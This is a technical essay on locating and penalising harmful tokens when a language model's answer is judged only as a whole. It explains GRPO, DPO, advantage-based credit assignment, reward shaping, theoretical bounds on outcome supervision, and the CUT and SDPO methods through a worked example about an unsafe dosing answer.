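# Locating and Penalising the Harmful Tokens in an Answer Judged Only as a Whole

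## From one verdict on a whole answer to penalties on single tokens

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. People or other programs usually judge the model's answer once, as a whole. Training then has to turn that one verdict into changes in how likely the model is to write each token. Researchers call this credit assignment, which means dividing responsibility for an outcome among the steps that led to it. The concern here is how to find and penalise the tokens that made an answer bad.

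We will use one example throughout. Suppose doubling the dose of a certain medicine is unsafe, but when a user asks whether they can take twice the dose tomorrow, the model answers "Yes, doubling the dose is safe." The answer has eight tokens: Yes / , / doubling / the / dose / is / safe / . (A real model might split "doubling" into two tokens, but this wouldn't affect what follows.) The verdict on the whole answer is "bad", even though the comma, "the" and "dose" would also appear in a good answer to the same question.

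### Tokens and log-probabilities

At every position the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. It draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its own context. With invented numbers, the dose answer might look like this:

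| Token | Probability in its context | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| , | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| doubling | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| the | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| dose | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| safe | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The product is about 0.12. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so training methods work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

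log p(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token 8)

Here the sum is about −2.15. Each token contributes its own term, which depends on context. The probability of 0.70 is for "safe" after "Yes, doubling the dose is". In the correct answer, "No, doubling the dose is not safe.", the same word would have a different probability and would do no harm.

To make a token more likely, a training program computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that raises the log-probability fastest. It then shifts the numbers in that direction, or in the opposite direction to make the token less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training method GRPO, writes the common training methods in a single form, in which each token's gradient is multiplied by a coefficient. A positive coefficient reinforces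 the token and a negative one penalises it. The dose answer needs eight coefficients, which training must derive from one verdict.

### Four kinds of verdict

A judge of a whole answer usually gives one of four kinds of feedback: a score such as 2 out of 10, a pass or fail, a preference for one answer over another, or a written account of what is wrong. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of training from human feedback, groups feedback in much the same way, into ratings, rankings and free-form language, with yes or no as the simplest rating.

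Verdicts do not always come from people. For computer code, the verdict may be whether the program passes its tests. For conversation, developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval as a number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which labellers choose between two answers to the same prompt and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher number. The reward model can then score answers that no labeller has seen.

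Of the four, only the written judgment refers to anything inside the answer. In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) define a judgment as an analysis of an answer's strengths and weaknesses by a human or an AI model, and call bare scores "information-sparse" by comparison. A judge of the dose answer might write, "This wrongly tells the user that a double dose is safe." That comment gives much more information than a score of zero, but it does not give the position of any token.

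The usual reason given for not asking people to mark the bad tokens is cost. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of marking stretches of text by hand and by model, calls the human work costly and hard to scale. Two studies that timed annotators give mixed evidence on how much extra time marking takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers. Choosing, marking the liked and disliked passages and ticking reasons for each took 455 seconds, only 9% more, presumably because most of the time went into careful reading either way. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that marking errors and stating preferences each took about six minutes per question,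 but annotators marked errors in only one answer, while they stated preferences for all the pairings of four answers.

Agreement between annotators is the harder obstacle. CH-Wang's annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so one might well have endorsed another's marks. That explanation is less convincing in translation, where marking errors is an established practice with written guidelines. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared the error marks of different human translation annotators and found an F1 of at most 0.51, even though a single shared character counted as a match. F1 measures how much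 two sets of marks overlap, and 1 is a perfect match. Language models did no better, with an F1 of 0.39 to 0.44 against the humans.

Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement, so the researchers collected factual labels for each sentence. These labels help locate errors in a long answer, but the dose answer has only one sentence, so labelling it adds nothing to the verdict on the whole answer.

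### One number for every token

The standard methods do not try to find the fault. They give the verdict to all the tokens alike.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) works from scores. For one prompt it samples a group of answers, scores each, and computes an advantage for each, a measure of how much better or worse than its companions the answer was:

advantage = (score of the answer − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

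Suppose the model answers the dose question four times. Three answers warn the user and score 1, while "Yes, doubling the dose is safe." scores 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the bad answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each good one +0.58. The basic version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* gives every token the advantage of its answer, so "Yes", the comma, "the" and the full stop all get −1.73.

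Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this must happen whenever the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count in full. At every position in the answer, the reward still to come is the final score and the group mean is the same, so the difference between them cannot depend on position. GRPO can therefore rank the answers in a group without distinguishing between the tokens within an answer. The proof leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which only rescales the result. It also implies that if all four answers call the double dose safe and so score 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

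An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well a partly written answer will turn out, so its advantages can differ from token to token. GRPO dropped that network, which had doubled the memory and computation needed.

Tokens with equal coefficients can still move by different amounts. The full GRPO objective also multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio between its current probability and its probability when the model wrote it, and limits the effect of that ratio. This can make the updates unequal, but *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that the inequality is unrelated to what each part contributed to the outcome. Gradients are also larger for tokens the model was less sure of. With the invented probabilities above, the largest would be for "doubling", which is harmless.

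However, uniform credit is more reasonable than it looks. Once the model has written "Yes", most continuations lead to a bad score, so GRPO tends to lower the probability of whichever token the model writes next. The probabilities at one position must add up to 1, so these changes cancel on average. This leaves mainly the penalty on "Yes", where a different choice would have led to a better score. Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO from REINFORCE, an older algorithm whose estimate of the right update is correct on average but varies widely from sample to sample.

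The cancelling takes many samples, though, and training uses only a few answers per prompt. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats an answer's advantage as the sum of its tokens' contributions. Each token's update then contains its own contribution plus those of all the other tokens, which are noise for that token. In an answer of eight tokens the noise may be tolerable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, calls the uniform rule a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. It reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per answer on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

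Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from pairs and needs no separate reward model. Take "No, doubling the dose is not safe." as the preferred answer and "Yes, doubling the dose is safe." as the rejected one. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive raises the log-probability of the first and lowers that of the second, and it multiplies both by the same factor:

factor = β × σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred))

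r(answer) is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from the start of training. The constant β controls how close training keeps the model to the reference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the ranking improves. At the first step the two models are identical, so both values of r are 0, and σ(0) is 0.5. With β set to 0.1, the factor is 0.05.

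Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, every token gets the same factor. All nine tokens of the preferred answer get +0.05 and all eight of the rejected answer get −0.05. *TIS-DPO* (2024), which proposes token weights as a remedy, attributes this uniform weighting to the derivation of DPO, which treats a whole answer as a single choice.

The averaging argument covers DPO less well, because DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not draw fresh alternatives to the comma. It raises the comma's probability after "No" in one answer and lowers it after "Yes" in the other, and these changes offset each other only to the extent that the model handles both contexts with the same internal numbers. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, cite several earlier findings that the probability of the preferred answer can fall during DPO, particularly when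 the two answers differ in only a few tokens, as they do in the dose pair.

### What a targeted penalty should achieve

Dutulescu and colleagues note that a rejected answer is "rarely incorrect in its entirety". It may contain true facts, correct intermediate calculations and sensible formatting, all of which the model will need in other answers. Similarly, Xu and colleagues want a model that learns from written judgments to keep the behaviour praised in them and correct what is criticised.

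For the dose answer, this means that after training the model should be much less likely to say that a double dose is safe. It should be no worse at putting a comma after an opening word, an article before "dose" or a full stop at the end, and it should still be able to discuss doubling a dose, since the next user may need a warning about it. The correct answer above uses seven of the eight tokens in the bad one, all except "Yes". It includes "safe" after "not", so a penalty that made "safe" less likely everywhere would also make the correct warning less likely. The penalty therefore has to apply to a token in its context. Whether that token is "Yes", "safe" or both depends on how we define a harmful token.

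The definition therefore comes first. The next steps are to locate candidate tokens with whatever verdict is available and to check that they are at fault. Penalising them makes sense only after that check, and it must be done without disrupting the rest of the model. The last step is to test whether the result is better than blaming all eight tokens equally.

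## Deciding what counts as a harmful token

"Harmful token" can mean a token that makes a bad outcome more likely, one that carries the bad content, or one that a critic flags. These can be different words in an answer such as "Yes, doubling the dose is safe", so a method that reliably finds one kind may still miss another.

### Harm by effect on the outcome

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on scores for its behaviour, has a standard measure of how much a single choice matters. The action value of a token, written Q, is the average final score the model would get if it wrote that token in a given context and then finished the answer in its usual way. The value of the context, written V, is the average score the model can expect before it has chosen the token. It equals the average of Q over all the tokens the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. Jia, Rakhlin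 and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a theoretical study of verdicts on whole answers and on single steps, define the advantage of a choice as the difference between the two:

A(context, token) = Q(context, token) − V(context)

This advantage compares a token with its alternatives at the same position, whereas GRPO's compares whole answers. If a token's advantage is negative, the token lowered the expected score.

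Suppose a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0. With invented numbers, the dose answer might look like this:

| Token | V before the token | Q of the token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.44 | 0.10 | −0.34 |
| , | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| doubling | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| the | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| dose | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| is | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| safe | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| . | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |

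Writing a token adds it to the context, so the Q in one row becomes the V in the next. The advantages add up to −0.44, which is the final score of 0 minus the expected score of 0.44 before the first token. About three quarters of the drop comes at "Yes". The expected score is already low before "safe", so that token can lower it only a little.

How harmful each token is depends on the model as well as on the sentence. Another model might write the same answer and receive the same verdict, even though it usually recovers from a bad opening and goes on to say that doubling the dose is risky. If its expected score were still 0.80 just before "safe" and 0.02 just after, "safe" would have an advantage of −0.78 and "Yes" would be almost harmless.

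Researchers can't observe Q directly in the text, so they either estimate it by having the model finish the answer many times from each point, or use Bayes' rule to infer changes in it from ratios of token probabilities.

Action value can also miss a falsehood that follows an earlier one. Suppose the answer went on, "Tripling it is safe too." Under a pass-or-fail verdict, the answer already had almost no chance of passing, so the second falsehood has an advantage close to 0, although it is more dangerous than the first.

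### Harm by content and harm by complaint

A fact-checker looking for the words that make the answer false would probably mark "safe", since replacing it with "dangerous" would make the statement about the dose true. Finding this kind of harm requires knowledge of medicine but not of the model, and the fact-checker would mark the same word whichever model wrote the sentence. This definition also covers the false claim about tripling, and the factual errors that Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark.

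The boundaries of a harmful span can be unclear. In the claim that doubling a dose is safe, "safe" is false only because it applies to a doubled dose, so the falsehood belongs to "doubling" and "safe" together. This may help explain why annotators who agree that a sentence is false disagree about where the error begins and ends. Omissions are even harder to locate, because when an answer leaves out a necessary warning, none of its tokens contains the bad content. Action value handles this case better, because the full stop gets a negative advantage for ending the answer before the warning.

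Which tokens a complaint points to depends on what the critic chose to mention. "This wrongly tells the user that a double dose is safe" refers mainly to "safe". Another critic of the same answer might write, "The answer agrees with the user too quickly", which refers to "Yes". A third might say that the model should have sent the user to a pharmacist, which refers to no token in the answer. Critics can also be wrong, or object to something stylistic that had no effect on the score.

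Action value is the most natural standard for training because it measures what training tries to improve. Content and complaints are often easier to observe and can substitute for it, but a detector that perfectly matches human error marks could still miss the "Yes" that led the model into the error.

### What the verdicts leave open

Whichever meaning one prefers, a verdict on the whole answer leaves much undecided. Take the simplest possible model of blame, in which each word has a fixed score wherever it appears, no score is above 0, and an answer's score is the sum over its tokens. Let a bad answer score −1 and a good one 0. The verdict on the dose answer gives one equation with eight unknowns:

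s(Yes) + s(,) + s(doubling) + s(the) + s(dose) + s(is) + s(safe) + s(.) = −1

Putting −1 on "safe" and 0 on everything else satisfies it. So does −1/8 on every token.

Now suppose a judge approves the answer "No, doubling the dose is dangerous." Its scores add up to 0 and none of them can be positive, so each must be 0. This clears the six tokens that the two answers share and leaves:

s(Yes) + s(safe) = −1

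"Yes" and "safe" both appear in the bad answer and neither appears in the good one, so repeating these two verdicts a thousand times would not show how much each word contributed. Knowing only which answer is preferred gives even less information. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) points out that preferences reveal only differences between totals, so adding the same amount to every total would leave the preferences unchanged.

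Another user asks about the usual dose, and the model correctly replies, "Yes, the usual dose is safe." Neither "Yes" nor "safe" is harmful by itself, and this answer also scores 0, so each word must score 0, which contradicts the equation above.

Allowing positive scores removes the contradiction but works poorly. All three verdicts come out right if "doubling" scores −1, "No" scores +1 and every other word scores 0. However, this penalises "doubling", which a correct warning needs. It also gives the wrong score to a fourth answer, "No, the usual dose is dangerous.", which is false and should score −1. This sentence contains exactly the words that remain when the words of the original bad answer are subtracted from those of the two good answers combined. Any fixed word scores that fit the first three verdicts must therefore give it 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1, which is higher than the score of either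 good answer.

So a token's score has to depend on its context. But then the comma after "Yes" and the comma after "No" have separate unknown scores, and the good answer no longer shows that any token in the bad one is harmless. Scores in context can be right, unlike fixed word scores, but they are harder to work out because a few verdicts hardly constrain them.

### Different token rewards, same best policy

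Some of this ambiguity does no damage. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based reward shaping, a way to change the reward for each step without changing the best policy. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here the model's probabilities for the next token in every context.) For an answer in which later rewards count in full, the rule is:

new reward = old reward + Φ(context after the token) − Φ(context before the token)

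The potential Φ can be any function of the prompt and the text so far, as long as it is 0 for a finished answer. When the new rewards are summed over an answer, every intermediate Φ cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The only Φ term left is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the ranking of the answers cannot change.

Suppose the verdict on the dose answer is a reward of −1 on the full stop. Let Φ be −1 for every unfinished answer that begins with "Yes", and 0 otherwise. "Yes" now gets −1, and the full stop gets −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0. If Φ instead drops to −1 only once the text says that the double dose is safe, the penalty moves to "safe". If Φ is V and the scores are 1 and 0, the new rewards equal the advantages in the table above. The best policy is the same in every case.

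The method works because it later cancels any penalty that turns out to be undeserved. For example, if the judge accepts the answer "Yes, but only if your doctor agrees.", the first potential still gives "Yes" −1, but it gives the full stop +1. A detector that penalises every opening "Yes" and never cancels the penalty can change which answer is best.

In a related result, Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage as the reward for each step leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever policy supplied the advantages. Advantages from the cautious model, which penalise "safe", and from the careless one, which penalise "Yes", would therefore lead to the same best policy if the estimates are accurate.

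Action value (Q) does not have this property, and Jia and colleagues call the common practice of using it as a step reward "theoretically incorrect". In a case they construct, the policy with the highest total Q falls short of the best expected score by at least a third of the full range. This happens because adding up Q counts the same future success again at every step. Suppose one opening leads to a vague answer of eight tokens that scores 0.6 however it continues. Another leads to a precise answer of the same length that scores 1, but the model usually spoils it, so Q stays at 0.1 until the last token. Total Q is 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 for the vague answer and 7 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.7 for the precise one. Training on Q would therefore favour the vague answer, while the advantages would add up to a higher total for the precise one.

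### One verdict per answer or one per step

Outcome supervision gives one verdict on the whole answer, while process supervision gives a verdict on every step. Process supervision provides more information, but theorists disagree about how much the extra information helps, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

Jia and colleagues give the most optimistic result. They assume that each step has a true reward which depends only on the current state and the action, and that the answer's score is the sum of these rewards. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the observed scores, then trains on those rewards as if someone had labelled every step. The error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of order

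H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) ÷ n)

H is the number of steps and n is the number of scored answers. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given state and how often the data contain that pair of state and action. If C is moderate, the loss from having only outcomes grows as a power of H, not exponentially.

Errors in the ratings of individual steps can be detected when many answers pass through the same state with different beginnings and endings. In a single answer, the method can overrate one step by 1 and underrate another by 1 and still get the right total. Across many such answers, these errors cannot cancel in every one, so the fit to the scores gets worse.

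This argument needs answers that share states, and at the level of tokens they rarely do. The state is the whole text so far, so two answers that differ in their first word share no later state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that, with tokens as actions, covering every step amounts to covering every complete answer. C then becomes very large. If the data came from a model that gave each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, a policy that always wrote that answer would have a C of about 38,000. At 1,000 tokens, C would exceed 10^45. The favourable bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful.

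Ren and Xie calculate more exactly how much extra data outcome supervision needs in offline learning, which uses a fixed collection of answers and samples no new ones. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so an answer with H steps can earn at most H in total. With good coverage, getting within ε of the best expected total takes on the order of H⁴/ε² scored answers, and they prove that no method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For process supervision they cite a lower bound of order H³/ε², so outcome supervision needs more answers by a factor of H.

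The hard case is a sequence of H choices between two actions, one of which is slightly better at each step. No choice affects any later one. The choices in the data are random, and each sequence gets a label of either 0 or H, with the chance of H proportional to the true total. The only difficulty is that every label mixes the effects of all H choices.

Ren and Xie keep the same row of choices but let a sequence pass only if all H of them match a hidden code, like a combination lock. A random sequence passes with probability 1/2^H, and a failure does not show which choice was wrong. Any method then needs on the order of 2^H sequences, or about a billion for a 30-step code, even though C is only 2. With a verdict on each step, a single sequence would reveal the whole code, because if a choice is wrong, the other option must be right.

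Safety verdicts resemble the lock more than the sum, because one dangerous sentence can spoil an otherwise good answer. But the lock is a worst case with random data, and a trained model starts much closer to the lock's code. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process that gets each step right 99% of the time. It gets every step right about 37% of the time, which would leave many successes to learn from.

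Emadi's main result concerns a different task, deciding from outcomes alone whether one particular step was good or bad. The analysis groups texts by their meaning and assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, leaving at most a fraction η of the statistical signal. To judge step t with a total error probability of at most ε, one then needs at least this many outcomes:

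n ≥ (1 − ε)² ÷ (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

Δ² measures how much the good and bad versions of the step differ immediately afterwards. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge a step up to about 110 steps from the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps. Collecting more outcomes helps little, because doubling their number extends the limit by fewer than seven steps when η is 0.9.

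The result depends on η being below 1, and how often that holds for language models is uncertain. Emadi's tests of the decay used artificial chains with a chosen η, while the experiments on real language-model reasoning tested other predictions. In the dose example, the first model hardly blurs anything, because an answer that starts with "Yes" nearly always ends badly. The blurring fits the cautious model better, because that model often repairs a bad opening.

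| Result | How steps make up the score | Main condition | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum | Data cover every action in every state | A power of the length |
| Ren and Xie, sum | Sum | Same kind of coverage | A power of the length, one factor of H more than the bound for step verdicts |
| Ren and Xie, lock | All steps must succeed | Same kind of coverage, random data | Exponential in the length |
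| Emadi | Pass or fail, from the final state | Each step blurs earlier differences | Exponential in the step's distance from the end |

These results are compatible. The lock violates the assumption that the score is a sum, and Emadi argues that the theory of Jia and colleagues does not cover long processes, because C grows exponentially with their length. Emadi also asks about a single step, while the other results concern the quality of the whole policy.

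### Learning without finding the fault

That last difference matters because a model can learn to answer well without anyone finding the faulty token. Suppose it samples both "Yes, doubling the dose is safe." and "No, doubling the dose is dangerous." The verdicts are enough to train it to write the second answer more often, whether the fault in the first lies in "Yes" or in "safe". The method of Jia and colleagues relies on the same fact, since its individual step rewards can be wrong as long as they rank policies correctly.

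Emadi's bound suggests that the steps that are hardest to judge affect the score least. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, the bound implies that a bad step 110 steps from the end changes the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A million outcomes are too few to detect the step reliably because it has almost no effect on them. The effects of many such steps could still add up, and a reader may care about a false statement in the middle of an answer even if the verdict does not depend on it.

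Finding the fault mainly saves effort. In the lock example, one sequence is enough when each step gets a verdict, but when only the whole sequence is judged, the number needed doubles with every extra step. Finding the fault also matters when training samples too few answers per prompt for the errors of uniform credit to average out. A detector's usefulness for training therefore depends on how much effort it saves, which its agreement with human error marks does not measure.

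## Finding the tokens with a written criticism

A person who reads the judgment "This wrongly tells the user that a double dose is safe" can find the faulty words in the answer, and a language model can often do something similar. Adding the criticism to the prompt changes the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, and they tend to change most at the words the criticism is about. Comparing a token's probability in two such contexts gives it a contrast score without anyone marking words by hand.

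In 2023 Xu and colleagues built a training method called Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT) on this comparison. Several methods from 2026 use the same idea in another form.

### Comparing criticism with praise

CUT gives the model an unusual task. The prompt contains a question and a judgment, and the model has to write an answer that deserves the judgment. A bad answer can then be the right thing to write, because it matches a judgment that criticises it. Xu and colleagues use three kinds of training example:

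| Kind | Answer | Judgment in the prompt | Does the answer suit the question? | Does it suit the question and judgment together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-P | Good | Real praise | Yes | Yes |
| Align-N | Bad | Real criticism | No | Yes |
| Misalign | Bad | Fake praise | No | No |

An Align-N example would combine "Yes, doubling the dose is safe." with the criticism above. The Misalign example has the same question and answer, but the judgment is something like "This answer is correct and careful." Since only the judgment differs, it must account for any difference in the token probabilities. CUT flags a token as harmful if

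p(token | question, criticism, earlier tokens) > λ × p(token | question, fake praise, earlier tokens)

Both probabilities come from the model in training. It writes nothing new at this stage and only processes the existing answer once with each judgment. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Token | Under criticism | Under praise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| , | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
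| doubling | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| dose | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| safe | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7.00 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A λ of 1.1 flags "Yes", "doubling" and "safe". A λ of 2 flags "Yes" and "safe", and a λ of 5 flags only "safe", the word a fact-checker would mark. Xu and colleagues chose λ from 1.1 and 1.2. Here 1.2 would just miss "doubling", since 1.2 × 0.25 is exactly 0.30 and a token must exceed that threshold to be flagged.

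A good reason to keep λ low is that the rule can never flag a token whose probability under praise is 1/λ or more, since no probability can exceed 1. When λ is 1.1, this exempts tokens above about 0.91, most of which are probably fixed by grammar. When λ is 5, the limit falls to 0.20, which exempts "Yes" however directly the criticism refers to that word.

A low λ has the opposite weakness of flagging rare tokens whose probability barely differs between criticism and praise. For example, the rule flags a token with a probability of 0.002 under criticism and 0.001 under praise. CUT deals with this by giving such tokens very small penalties.

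### How CUT trains on the flags

Training minimises a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. The first part of CUT's loss applies to bad answers:

L₁ = −(1/N) × [ Σ log p + Σ α × p_crit^γ × log(1 − p) ]

The first sum covers the unflagged tokens and the second covers the flagged ones. N is the number of tokens in the answer, p is a token's probability with no judgment in the prompt, and p_crit is its probability with the criticism in the prompt. Minimising L₁ raises p for unflagged tokens and lowers it for flagged ones. Lowering a probability through log(1 − p) is called unlikelihood training.

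The dynamic weight, α × p_crit^γ, gives a larger penalty to tokens that are more likely under the criticism. Xu and colleagues selected α from 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and γ from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. If α and γ are both 1 and λ is 1.1, the weights are 0.60 for "Yes", 0.30 for "doubling" and 0.70 for "safe". When the prompt contains no judgment, these tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70, as given earlier. The resulting penalty terms, before division by N, are 0.55, 0.21 and 0.84, with the smallest going to "doubling", which should not have been flagged.

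CUT trains on every unflagged token as if it were correct, so it reinforces any harmful token it misses. With λ at 5, CUT would make the model more likely to open with "Yes".

The second part of the loss compares Align-P with Align-N. For a good answer, it raises the probability of the whole answer given the question alone. For a bad answer, it raises the probability given the question and the criticism:

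L₂ = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens), if the answer is good

L₂ = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | question, criticism, earlier tokens), if the answer is bad

The model thus learns to call a double dose safe when the prompt contains a criticism that fits that answer, but users' prompts contain no such criticism. This training should also keep the detector working, because it raises the probabilities on the criticism side of the rule. The full loss is L₁ + L₂.

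Xu and colleagues removed parts of CUT one at a time and tested the resulting models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The starting model, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-13b, scored 45.44, and full CUT raised this to 52.58. The score was 48.84 without the dynamic weight and 47.24 without the part of L₂ for bad answers. Removing L₁ lowered it to 39.01, below the starting model's score. When they applied the penalty to every token of the bad answers, training did not converge.

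### What CUT achieved

Xu and colleagues trained on 1,317 existing judgments and tested the models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 rates a model's answer above one from DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval before CUT | After CUT |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13b | 1.87 | 61.06 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 69.33 | 82.75 |
| LLaMA2-chat-13b | 81.09 | 90.73 |
| LLaMA2-chat-70b | 92.70 | 93.04 |
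| llama3-8b-instruct | 93.79 | 94.09 |

The first row is the best-known result but the hardest to interpret. LLaMA2-13b had not been trained to follow instructions, so much of its gain probably came from learning to answer at all. The best of the other judgment-based methods reached only 10.22 from the same starting model. However, those methods learned from flawed answers or from revisions that the untrained model wrote itself. None of the comparisons used good answers from a stronger source.

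The gain on llama3-8b-instruct was only 0.30 points. The limited room for improvement above 93.79 explains at most part of this, because the same model's TruthfulQA score also barely rose, from 51.65 to 51.82. CUT's main results come from an earlier generation of models, so they don't show that the method would help a well-trained current one.

Xu and colleagues also compared CUT with DPO, using 1,000 instructions with four answers each. They trained DPO on every pair of answers with different scores, and CUT on a written judgment of each answer. CUT scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, by 37.54 points with one starting model and 23.04 with the other, while DPO did slightly better on two multiple-choice tests. The researchers say that a fair comparison is difficult, because DPO used the scores that came with the data, whereas CUT used new judgments from GPT-4, which they had asked to identify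 precise mistakes. Some of CUT's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from its training method.

They asked for new judgments because the original ones mostly praised the answers. With the original judgments, CUT did worse on all five tests. Judging by the rule, this is probably because the two contexts hardly differ when the supposed criticism is mostly praise, so few ratios exceed λ and L₁ trains the model to repeat nearly all of the bad answer.

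The method also depends on an accurate judge. With GPT-4 judging 1,000 of its new answers in each round, LLaMA2-chat-13b rose to 91.68 on AlpacaEval after four rounds and fell to 90.68 after the fifth. Xu and colleagues then trained a cheaper judge from the same 13-billion-parameter model. A judge trained on 5,000 of GPT-4's judgments produced a gain of 4.17 points, but one trained on 3,000 helped little. Adding the original 1,317 judgments to the training data made the judge worse, and it produced criticisms such as "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100." CUT has no safeguard against such criticisms, which can lead the rule to flag correct tokens.

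### Rescoring an answer after feedback

In 2026 the comparison reappeared under the name self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher's prompt contains extra information.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message, a failed test or a judge's comment. A program then puts the question and the feedback into a new prompt with an instruction to solve the question correctly. The model does not write a second answer. Instead, the program computes how likely the tokens of the first answer are under the new prompt. Each token's advantage is

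log [ p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) ÷ p(token | question, earlier tokens) ]

SDPO's contrast has the opposite sign to CUT's. Harmful tokens become more likely when CUT prompts the model for an answer that deserves the criticism, but less likely when SDPO prompts it for a correct answer, so a negative advantage in SDPO means a penalty.

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's answer uses `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The negative scores fall on the tokens where the code needs to change, and most other tokens score close to zero, even though the feedback contains no corrected code.

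SDPO also scores tokens that the model did not write. In an invented example, the model's probabilities for the first token of the dose answer are 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.30 for "No", and the criticism changes them to 0.05 and 0.90. "Yes" then gets a score of log(0.05 ÷ 0.60) = −2.48, and "No" gets log(0.90 ÷ 0.30) = +1.10. CUT's penalty would only lower the probability of "Yes", while SDPO also identifies "No" as the replacement.

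The training loss adds up a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence over all positions. This quantity measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

loss = Σ over positions, Σ over candidate tokens, of p_student × log(p_student ÷ p_teacher)

Training changes only the student's side of this formula, because otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and stop reflecting the feedback. To save memory, the program handles the 100 or so most likely candidates separately and groups the rest. The method adds one pass over the existing answer, which takes much less time than generating a new one.

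If the only feedback is pass or fail, SDPO can use a successful answer from the same group as feedback for a failed one. If every answer in the group fails, GRPO gets no training signal, but SDPO can still use any error messages or comments.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 131 competitive programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, with no written feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

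In another experiment, the researchers gave every token the average of SDPO's scores over its answer, which kept the extra information from the feedback but removed all detail about position. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so some of SDPO's advantage comes from the feedback itself rather than from finding the right tokens.

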